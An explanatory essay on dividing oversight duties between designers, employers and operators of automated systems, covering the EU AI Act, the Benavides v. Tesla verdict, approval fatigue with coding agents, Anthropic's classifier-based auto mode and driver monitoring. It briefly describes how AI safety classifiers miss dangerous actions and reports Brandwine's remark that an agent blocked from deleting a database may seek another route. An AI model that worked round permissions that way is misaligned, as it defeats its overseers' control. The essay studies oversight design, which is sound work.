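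The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that developers often align models by training them on users' approval, which relies on the same judgement that is failing. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can push the model to produce more of it, which tires and misleads users further. They present this loop as a possibility and have not observed a complete case of it. If it does occur, an operator's complacency damages the developer's product, so the developer has a selfish reason to prevent it.

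That reason may not be enough, because early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance, and developers have to sell to those users. By the five-part test, developers have the information, skill and authority to build these supports but may lack the motive. Many users also have no deployer above them. A freelance programmer who runs an agent on her own laptop has nobody to schedule her breaks or separate her roles, so she has to supply whatever the developer leaves out.

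### What European law requires

Regulation is one way to supply the motive. The European Union's AI Act divides the duties between the "provider" of a system, usually its developer, and the "deployer". Its oversight rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit.

*Article 14*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Sterz and colleagues quote the abilities that providers must give overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

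The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

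Together the two articles cover information, skill and authority. Neither mentions time, although a court might interpret "necessary support" to include it. Sterz and colleagues note that the Act also has little direct equivalent to their condition that overseers have fitting intentions, though they think its heavy penalties will encourage compliance. Law may be a poor way to influence motives anyway. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

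Neither article places a duty on the overseer, which is nearly the opposite of what happened in Arizona. An overseer in Europe may still face discipline or prosecution under other rules.

The clause on automation bias looks like the weakest of the provider's duties. The provider must help the overseer remain aware of a tendency that, on Parasuraman and Manzey's evidence, neither training nor instructions prevent. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say the Act divides responsibility for this bias asymmetrically between providers and deployers. A provider could probably claim to have met its duty by putting a warning in the manual, while the deployer controls the workload that makes the bias likely.

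Human oversight is also difficult to prove. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that companies asked to document it tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has the authority to stop the system or the time to examine it.

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

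The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also changes some of the duties. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level of it. For some high-risk products, the Commission may limit the provider's duties, including those under Article 14, where other product law protects people equally well. The list of duties it may limit does not include the deployer's duties under Article 26. Cars and aircraft fall under separate legislation, so neither article would directly govern a case like Tempe.

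### The Benavides verdict

U.S. courts have considered the division of responsibility mostly after someone was hurt. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

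In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that Tesla must pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for and did too little to keep them attentive.

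The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed with other trade groups, gives the fullest defence of the manufacturer. The plaintiffs had said that the car needed three more safeguards: software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief answers that these features were not standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a design by what was known when the company made it. McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the assistance, and the brief argues that no car of that year could have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could cause a rear-end collision if the system reacted to a false alarm.

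The point about the accelerator is a strong objection to the claim that better braking would have saved Benavides, but a weaker one to the argument for the other two safeguards. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, or if the car had warned McGee as soon as he looked down, he might not have kept searching for the phone. By December 2018, Uber had fitted its test cars with a camera that chimed when drivers were inattentive. Those cars were a small, supervised fleet, very different from a car on general sale, but they show that the idea was available four months before the crash.

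The verdict may still be overturned. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page listed the appeal as pending that August. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the foundation says the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the driver's larger share of the fault does not determine how badly the manufacturer behaved.

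The verdict is a limited precedent. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and Marquette Law School notes that under the rules of most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla. So a manufacturer may have to pay for failing to keep drivers attentive mainly when an inattentive driver hurts someone else.

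McGee was also driving his own car, so nobody held the leader's duties. No employer had trained him, chosen his hours or reviewed his video. Only he and Tesla could have prevented the lapse, and only Tesla could have changed every car of that model.

### The case for a strict individual duty

Some people would simplify the division of duties by holding the operator responsible for every lapse, whatever the design of the machine or the staffing of the shift. There are good reasons for this. The operator is often the only person present when the machine fails, and she has the job because designers cannot foresee every failure. Naming one person also prevents several people who share a screen from each assuming that another is watching. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their conduct may work harder to stay informed and attentive. Operators also deserve to be treated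 as adults. Vasquez knew the phone rule, and McGee admitted that he had been reaching for his phone. If every lapse is attributed to the system, then presumably operators should get no credit for the failures they catch.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argues that if a company that adds a safety feature faces more liability than one that adds nothing, companies may leave the feature out, and more people will die. This is a reasonable worry about verdicts that require technology nobody sells, but it is less persuasive about a feature that makes drivers feel able to look away, because the company has then given drivers the new job of monitoring the system and knows more than they do about how people perform it.

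One argument against holding operators to a strict duty is that punishment can deter what people choose to do, but operators often drift away from checking without noticing. The thought of losing his job could hardly have deterred the Pittsburgh operator who did not remember typing on his phone. Lapses also become more likely as the number of operators grows. If each of the 254 operators in Tempe had only a 1% chance of a serious lapse in a given month, independently of the others, the chance of a month with no lapse would be about 8%. At that rate, a company could not rely on every operator meeting a strict duty.

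Strictness can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report whenever she overrides a system may let a bad output stand because she fears she cannot justify the override. If blame reliably falls on the operator alone, the people who could change the machine or the rota have less reason to do so.

It seems right to hold operators to a strict duty for what they knowingly choose. An operator can put her phone away, arrive rested, and say when she can no longer concentrate. If she does none of these, the staffing policy is a poor excuse. A strict duty to achieve results, such as never missing a failure, seems wrong because no operator can guarantee them. The argument for naming one responsible person is still sound, and it applies to designers and leaders too. Each duty should have one owner, but the same person need not own every duty.

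### A worked division of duties

A hypothetical water company uses an automatic controller to set the chlorine dose at a treatment works. One operator per shift watches it while handling pump alarms and telephone calls. A shift supervisor is in the same building, and a works engineer looks after the equipment. The controller's supplier has its own engineer. An operations manager runs the works, and a safety manager reports directly to the chief executive.

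The controller drifts off the correct dose about once every 480 hours. Each hour of wrong dosing spoils water that the company must throw away, and one check costs about as much as one minute of wrong dosing. The earlier formula for the best checking interval gives √(2 × 480/60), or four hours. Treated water stays in a tank for six hours before it reaches customers, so even if a fault begins just after one check, the operator has two hours after the next check to stop the dosing and divert the water.

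Each owner in the table must pass the five-part test. The backup steps in when the owner is absent or the proof is missing. The proof must come from doing the work, so signatures and organisational charts do not count.

| Duty | Owner | Backup | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how often the controller fails | Supplier's engineer | Works engineer | Fault log with start and end times |
| Provide an alarm for when the dose and the chlorine reading disagree | Supplier's engineer | Works engineer | Result of a monthly test with a false reading |
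| Set the checking interval and revise it | Operations manager | Works engineer | Dated calculation from the latest fault log |
| Check the dose every four hours | Operator | Shift supervisor | Result of a water sample taken by hand |
| Cover calls and pump alarms during each check | Shift supervisor | Operations manager | Log of who answered |
| Stop the dosing when a check looks wrong | Operator | Shift supervisor | Time taken to stop it in a quarterly drill |
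| Say when too tired to continue | Operator | Shift supervisor | Entry in the shift log |
| Keep operators able to dose by hand | Operations manager | Shift supervisor | Hours of manual dosing by each operator |
| Find missed checks and act on them | Safety manager | Chief executive | Monthly list of missed samples and the action taken |

The operator uses a water sample to prove she did her check because she cannot copy the result from the controller's screen. The safety manager looks for missed checks because the operations manager, who is also responsible for output, would have a reason not to find them.

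Suppose the shift supervisor, who is the backup for the four-hourly check, works only days. The table is then wrong even though every box has a name in it, because the backup is asleep at three in the morning. The operations manager could pay for a night supervisor. Or she could ask the supplier to make the controller sound an alarm at the on-call engineer's house when a sample result is late. This would cost less and give the engineer up to two hours to reach the works before bad water left the tank.

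## What designers can do: deciding when to rely on a person and making monitoring possible

The water company can rely on an operator who checks every four hours because treated water spends six hours in a tank before it reaches anyone. If the water spent only ten minutes there, the same checks would protect almost nobody. The size of the tank matters more than anything on the operator's screen, and she had no say in it. Designers should therefore decide whether a person can do the job at all before they work on alarms and displays.

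### Whether a person can be the safeguard

If the operator is the only safeguard, every failure she misses becomes an accident, so

accidents per year = machine failures per year × miss rate.

Designers put most of their effort into making the machine fail less often, but this may also make operators less likely to catch the failures that remain, because an operator who seldom sees a failure has less reason to look for one.

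In an invented example, a machine fails 100 times a year and its operator misses 20% of the failures, so there are 20 accidents. The designers then improve the machine so that it fails only 50 times a year, but the operator becomes less attentive and misses 50% of the failures, so there are 25 accidents. The table adds further cases, including one with an independent technical safeguard, such as an automatic cut-out that stops the machine when a separate sensor detects danger.

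| Arrangement | Failures | Operator misses | Cut-out stops, of those missed | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 100 | 20% | No cut-out | 20 |
| Improved machine | 50 | 50% | No cut-out | 25 |
| Improved machine, operator as attentive as before | 50 | 20% | No cut-out | 10 |
| Improved machine with cut-out | 50 | 50% | 90% | 2.5 |
| Same, but operator stops looking | 50 | 100% | 90% | 5 |
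| Cut-out shares the operator's blind spots | 50 | 50% | 40% | 15 |

The improvement would have been a net benefit if the miss rate had stayed below 40%. It did not, and designers who tested only the machine would never find that out. The cut-out helps more than restoring the operator's attention would, and it still helps if she relies on it so heavily that she stops looking. But it has to work on the failures she misses, which are probably harder to detect than average. A cut-out that reads the same faulty sensor as the operator's display adds very little protection.

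How much the miss rate rises in practice is uncertain. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the steadiness of the automation mattered more than its reliability. A designer with no measurement could assume a miss rate of 50%, which is roughly what Molloy and Parasuraman found when automation failed only once. If that rate would lead to an intolerable number of accidents, the first line of defence has to be something other than the person, who can still be useful as a second.

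Small error rates matter more for AI agents because they take so many steps. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, as saying that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops gives about a 35% chance of success. The chance is closer to 37% if errors are independent and nobody corrects any. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors would raise it to 82%, so step-by-step review could be very useful if people were good at it.

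Garman was introducing AWS Greenlight, a product that uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical proof, to hold agents to fixed rules. Fatigue doesn't affect this kind of safeguard, but it covers only the rules that somebody thought to write. A rule that stops an agent from paying out more than $500 won't catch a $400 payment to the wrong supplier.

### How much time the operator has

The operator's warning time runs from the first usable warning until the harm occurs. A warning is usable if it identifies the problem clearly enough for her to act. Within that time she has to notice the warning, understand it, choose an action and carry it out, and the machine has to respond.

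Suppose an alarm on a packaging line sounds 12 seconds before a jam wrecks the machinery. The operator takes three seconds to reach the screen, five to work out which of four belts is jamming, and one to press the stop button. The belt takes four more seconds to halt. The total is 13 seconds, so the belt always stops too late, even though the operator has done nothing wrong. An alarm that identified the belt might save three or four seconds. The designer could also run the line more slowly or have the sensor stop the belt directly. Telling the operator to hurry would mostly cut the time she spends understanding the problem, and rushing that step causes mistakes.

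A designer should allow for slow operators, because if the typical operator needs all the time available, about half of operators will respond too late. In the Tempe crash, the alert came too late for even the fastest driver. A more sensitive sensor can warn operators earlier, but it will also give more false alarms, and operators may start to ignore them.

Sometimes the driver gets no warning at all. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating 3.2 million Teslas after crashes in fog and similar conditions where the car did not warn drivers to take over, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Without an alert, the driver can start to react only once she notices the danger herself. Fog also makes the danger harder for her to see, so she is a poor backup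 for the car's cameras when they are most likely to fail.

Designers of software agents have an advantage because they can usually make the machine wait. An agent that asks permission before it deletes a file gives its user as long as she likes to decide, so the main limit is her attention rather than time. Designers can also make actions reversible, which delays the harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in auto mode Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can edit files inside a project without a separate safety check, partly because the user can review the edits later using version control (software that keeps earlier copies).

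### Keeping the operator involved

Designers can help operators stay attentive by giving the automated task back to them for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiment, with three 30-minute sessions and automated monitoring of the engines. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set criterion took it over. The task stayed automated throughout for the rest of the participants.

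Every group detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups with a handover detected significantly more. This remedy takes little time, ten minutes in an hour and a half, though the experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes afterwards. Returning the task to everyone is probably more practical than returning it only to poor monitors, because identifying them requires knowing how many failures each operator misses, and most real work has too few failures to tell.

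Later research supports the general idea, though the benefit is smaller than advocates might hope. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine as conditions change. Adaptive automation improved safety-related measures by about 0.30 standard deviations compared with fixed automation or manual work (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). With an improvement of that size, the average person using adaptive automation would do better than about 62% of those without it. The studies measured outcomes such as detecting critical events and recovering from failures, because accidents are rare in laboratory studies.

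What triggers the handover also seems to matter. Handovers triggered by the operator's state, such as her workload, gave the largest gains, and those triggered by a drop in her performance the smallest and least consistent. Johnson suggests that performance-triggered handovers can frustrate operators, because the machine takes over just when they think they can recover from a small error. An unexpected handover can also leave the operator unsure who is in control, so the display should show who has the task and why it moved. It is still unclear whether adaptive automation preserves skill over the long term. Only two of the studies had people do the task manually afterwards, and their results were mixed.

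Designers also choose how much of the task to automate. A program for a power grid might collect readings, work out that a line is overloading, recommend which line to disconnect, or disconnect it. Researchers say the degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed and poorer awareness of the situation. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

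The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. The correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in routine work and −0.34 when people had to resume the task after a breakdown. In six studies where the more automated version chose or recommended the action and the less automated one only supplied information, the correlations were +0.68 in routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Taking the choice of action away from the person who must step in therefore seems especially risky. The −0.90 is less certain, however, because few of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and the figure appears to rest on two of them.

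In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. They found no such trade-off and concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested a failure of the automation, because a valve in the plant stuck while the computerised procedures, whose degree of automation varied, kept working. They added that the study had no measure of routine performance and that the operators' own ratings showed the trend the model predicts. Still, they conceded that the evidence from complex real work is ambiguous and that their meta-analysis had few studies of real operators.

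The reply is convincing about the valve, but it also limits where the lumberjack model applies. The meta-analysis gives a designer little reason to limit automation if she mainly expects the plant to fail while the automated assistant keeps working. If she expects the assistant itself to fail, leaving a person to take over, it is probably worth giving up some routine performance so that the person keeps making some of the choices.

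### Asking for the person's judgement first

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, a bias called anchoring. A designer can counter this by having the person commit to an answer first. For example, a loan officer might record that she would lend £8,000 before a program shows her its figure of £20,000. She can see from the gap that the application needs a second look. If she had seen £20,000 first, she might have found reasons to agree with it.

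Mitchell and colleagues point out that this also leaves a record to check later. They suggest lighter versions too. The user can choose whether and when to see the machine's answer, or the program can prompt her at a high-stakes moment to say what evidence would change her mind. It can also offer several options, so that she has to choose among them instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

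All of these take time, and people can learn to satisfy them without thinking. They will soon answer yes automatically to "Have you considered the risks?", whereas entering a figure in pounds takes at least some thought. Asking for a prior judgement suits decisions that a person makes a few times a day with the facts in front of her. It works much less well when an agent issues hundreds of commands in an afternoon, because nobody can predict each command before reading it. The designer of such a system first has to decide which actions need a person at all.

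### Approval prompts in coding agents

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change by default. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

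Other figures suggest that users were trying to avoid the prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

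That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main problem if people missed 83% of the dangerous commands when they were fresh. Enforced breaks might bring a tired reviewer back to catching 17%, which is still very poor. In Garman's example, a reviewer who caught errors at the testers' overall rate would raise the chance of a clean run only from 37% to 42%.

The study also shows that a person adds little behind a good automated check. The check blocked 937 commands, and testers caught only six of the 116 that it let through, or about 5%. That is well below their overall rate, so the commands that the check missed were also harder for people to catch.

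Several limitations weaken the result. Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and it benefits when users let its agents work for longer without interruption. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs, and people may take more care with their own files. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Even so, only a very large bias could explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

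The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, sorts actions by how much harm they could do. Reading and searching files need no check, nor do edits inside the project. A separate AI model, the classifier, examines everything else, including shell commands and actions that reach outside the project. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

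In a test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, someone who tells an agent to "clean up" a proposed change probably hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Users already know what they want, whereas a classifier has to infer it, so asking them what they have permitted seems a better use of their attention than asking whether a command is dangerous.

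Users also push back more on larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of those rejections must reflect taste, but they suggest that people read the plans. An agent can still depart from an approved plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A designer who asks users to approve plans instead of individual actions therefore needs a way to stop the agent when it departs from the plan.

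Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026, but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers depend on) themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own code, but reviews each action when the work touches other teams. He can review these actions carefully in part because he no longer has to approve everything else.

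### Amazon's argument and the replies

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued more broadly against repeated approval in a June 2026 interview with the technology site The Register. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he said that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency. He calls this normalization of deviance: people take shortcuts, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice.

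Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it was acting for. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible. Because accountability can't undo damage such as a deleted database, Amazon also bans certain destructive actions, sets a maximum on each agent's permissions, and generates narrower permissions for each task.

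Brandwine admits that permissions have limits, because an agent set on deleting a database may look for another way when the first is blocked. He says that explaining to the agent why the deletion would do damage has worked much better. Designers should probably use both permissions and explanations, and test whether the agent can still reach the forbidden result another way.

Hembree (2026) replied in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon has a commercial interest in removing human checkpoints, because customers can then run thousands more agents on its cloud, but that this does not make Brandwine wrong. AWS now sells Greenlight as a substitute for checking each step, which makes that interest even clearer.

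Amazon's own conduct complicates Brandwine's argument. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that, after a series of outages, the company added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI help. Amazon maintained that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. The reviews suggest that Amazon still finds human judgement useful before a change goes live. They don't necessarily contradict Brandwine, because a senior engineer examining a finished change can take her time and see all of it, unlike someone approving hundreds of separate commands.

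Another objection is that fixed rules cover only what their writers foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so people have to assess its work while it runs. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify routine prompts, which the testers mostly approved even when the command was plainly dangerous.

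Brandwine seems right about repeated approval, but accountability can work if people are held accountable for the right decision. By the five-part test, an engineer can be accountable for choosing what an agent is allowed to do, because she decides once and has time to think, but not in any meaningful way for each of the thousand steps that follow. If the company disciplines her for one of those steps after giving her no practical way to prevent it, she becomes another example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

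### Cameras that watch the driver

A car on a motorway can't stop and wait for approval, so its designers have to keep the driver's attention on the road. Many driver-assistance systems do this with a camera inside the cabin. Software uses the position of the driver's head and eyes to estimate whether she is looking ahead. If she looks away for too long, the car warns her, usually more insistently the longer she looks away. The camera is an improvement on sensors that only check for a hand on the wheel, since a driver can rest a hand there while reading her phone.

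A warning of this kind concerns the driver, so it can come before there is any hazard on the road. But if the camera waits three seconds before sounding, a car at 70 mph travels about 94 metres before the driver is warned. With a shorter delay, checking a mirror would set off the warning, and drivers might learn to ignore it.

It's unclear how much these systems change where drivers look. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that earlier studies disagreed, and that some found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of attention, because someone can look at the road while thinking about something else.

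Drivers can also defeat the camera. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US government whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera, when visibility is poor, or when drivers wear sunglasses or hats to interfere with detection. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Some of the videos may be staged, and they don't show how common sleeping at the wheel is. But if even a few are genuine, drivers were still getting past Tesla's safeguards well after it recalled about two million cars in 2023 to improve them. Tesla says its systems require "fully attentive" drivers.

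NHTSA's open investigations mostly concern other parts of the problem. One is about how much warning drivers get, because alerts were missing in poor visibility, and it moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026. Another, opened in October 2025 and covering 2.9 million cars, is about how often the driving system itself goes wrong. According to the Associated Press, Teslas using self-driving technology reportedly broke traffic laws in 58 incidents, which led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. A driver supervising a car that may run a red light needs to be watching before it does so, and a camera can help with that only if it works.

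Attention monitoring cannot prevent some crashes. In June 2026 a Tesla left a street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman inside her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He may have been watching the road the whole time, in which case a camera that tracked only his gaze would not have detected a problem.

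Claims Journal also reported in April 2026 that the NTSB says hands-free driving systems do not improve safety. That should worry manufacturers who present them as a safety feature, because a system with no net effect on safety could be preventing some crashes while inattention causes others.

Designers also have to decide what the car does when the driver doesn't respond. A sleeping driver may not hear a chime, and more chimes are unlikely to work, so the car should slow down and stop somewhere safe without the driver's help. It should treat a covered camera like a driver who isn't looking, and not switch the assistance on. In a commercial fleet, a supervisor could follow up with the driver afterwards, but a private owner has no supervisor, so the car has to handle the lapse by itself.

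## What the operator can do, and the limits of trying harder

A car that stops itself when the driver falls asleep limits the damage, but it can't send her to bed the night before. Some duties stay with the operator because nobody else has the information or is in a position to act. In roughly the order they come up in a day's work, she should:

1. Arrive fit for work.
2. Know how the system fails.
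3. Follow a planned scan.
4. Form her own view before accepting the machine's.
5. Test the result with evidence that could show it to be wrong.
6. Say when her attention is failing.
7. Report lapses, including harmless ones.

An operator who makes an effort can usually arrive at work rested, but effort does much less to help her find a fault she doesn't know how to look for.

A case in MLIT's *メルマガ「運輸安全」* (2010), a safety newsletter from Japan's transport ministry, shows why fitness for work has to start with the individual. A truck driver fell asleep on a motorway and drove into roadworks, killing four workers. On his days off earlier that week, he had driven for another haulage company without his employer's permission. The day before the crash he worked from 2 a.m. to 6 p.m., and he set off again at 2 a.m. A manager should have checked his condition face to face before he left, but the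 manager was late and nobody else was covering. The employer was at fault for the 16-hour day and the missing check, but only the driver could have told it about the second job.

Operators also need to know the limits of a machine that is working properly. The same newsletter describes a Boeing 737 with 133 people on board that landed on a taxiway at Akita Airport instead of the runway beside it. The captain was using a head-up display, which overlays flight information on the view outside, and he thought its guidance cue pointed to the runway. On this approach it didn't, because the radio beacon he was following led along a line 150 metres to one side of the runway's centre line and much closer to the taxiway's. He noticed the lights showing the approach angle were too far away, when they should have been right beside the runway, but he landed anyway. Nobody was hurt. MLIT advises people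 not to talk themselves out of such a doubt, but to settle it another way. The captain could have asked the controller or broken off the approach.

### Practising on a machine that fails

Telling operators that a machine has limits is easy, but it may not change what they do. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) compared warning people about failures with letting them experience some. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. They could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and other readings. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters made sure they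 knew about the misses.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the trained students also missed it. The warned students had apparently learned almost as much from one real failure as the others had from training.

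But the training did not help with another kind of failure. At the last fault, the aid correctly raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. Most of these students had not checked all the readings they needed, but a fifth had, and still followed the wrong diagnosis. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, the students who later avoided the mistake had checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who made it.

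Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look at the system any more often while the aid was silent.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. The conflict with these results is fairly small, because experiencing a failure reduced only similar errors, and the warning by itself didn't protect most students from the first failure. The groups were also small, with about a dozen students each, and because the test came right after the training, it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

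An operator should therefore ask to practise handling each way her machine can fail. At the waterworks, this would mean at least one drill in which the chlorine dose drifts and no alarm sounds, and another in which the alarm sounds but the display shows the wrong cause.

### Pointing and calling

The students who avoided the wrong repair had kept checking while nothing was wrong, which is hard to do for months. To help train drivers keep checking, Japanese railways have them point at each signal they approach and call out what it shows. Locomotive crews began calling signals to each other in the early 1900s and added the pointing some decades later. In a 1994 study by the Railway Technical Research Institute, the method cut mistakes in a simple task by almost 85%.

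To find out why pointing and calling helps, Shigemori, Sato and colleagues later tested five possible effects in five experiments (*Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, 2013). MLIT describes five such experiments from the same institute, and the results are more mixed than the 85% figure suggests. Pointing helped people count scattered dots. Calling out made them less likely to press a button in haste when the signal meant "don't press". It also helped them remember the colour of the previous signal, but made them worse at remembering the colour of the one three signals back.

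In another of the experiments, people had to switch between two rules for choosing a number. Pointing reduced their errors, but a one-second pause worked about as well, so the benefit probably came from slowing down. Reaction times in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, 1996) also gave some support to the idea that the gesture prevents hasty responses.

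In the experiment closest to supervisory control, about 20 people watched for a rare signal for an hour. In the second half-hour, people who pointed with a bent arm and spoke at a moderate volume made fewer errors than people who did neither. Pointing with a straight arm and speaking loudly led to more errors than using no technique, a rare measured case of extra effort making performance worse. MLIT attributes the increase to fatigue.

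Pointing also directs people's gaze more than it helps them notice things. Haga (2007), in *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement*, tracked the eyes of 20 students while they compared simple shapes. The students who pointed looked directly at the shape in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the others. On the last trial, Haga put a small gap in one corner of a triangle. Three of the ten students who pointed noticed it, as did two of the ten who did not point. With groups this small, Haga could easily have missed a real difference, but most of the students who pointed still missed the gap, which they were not expecting.

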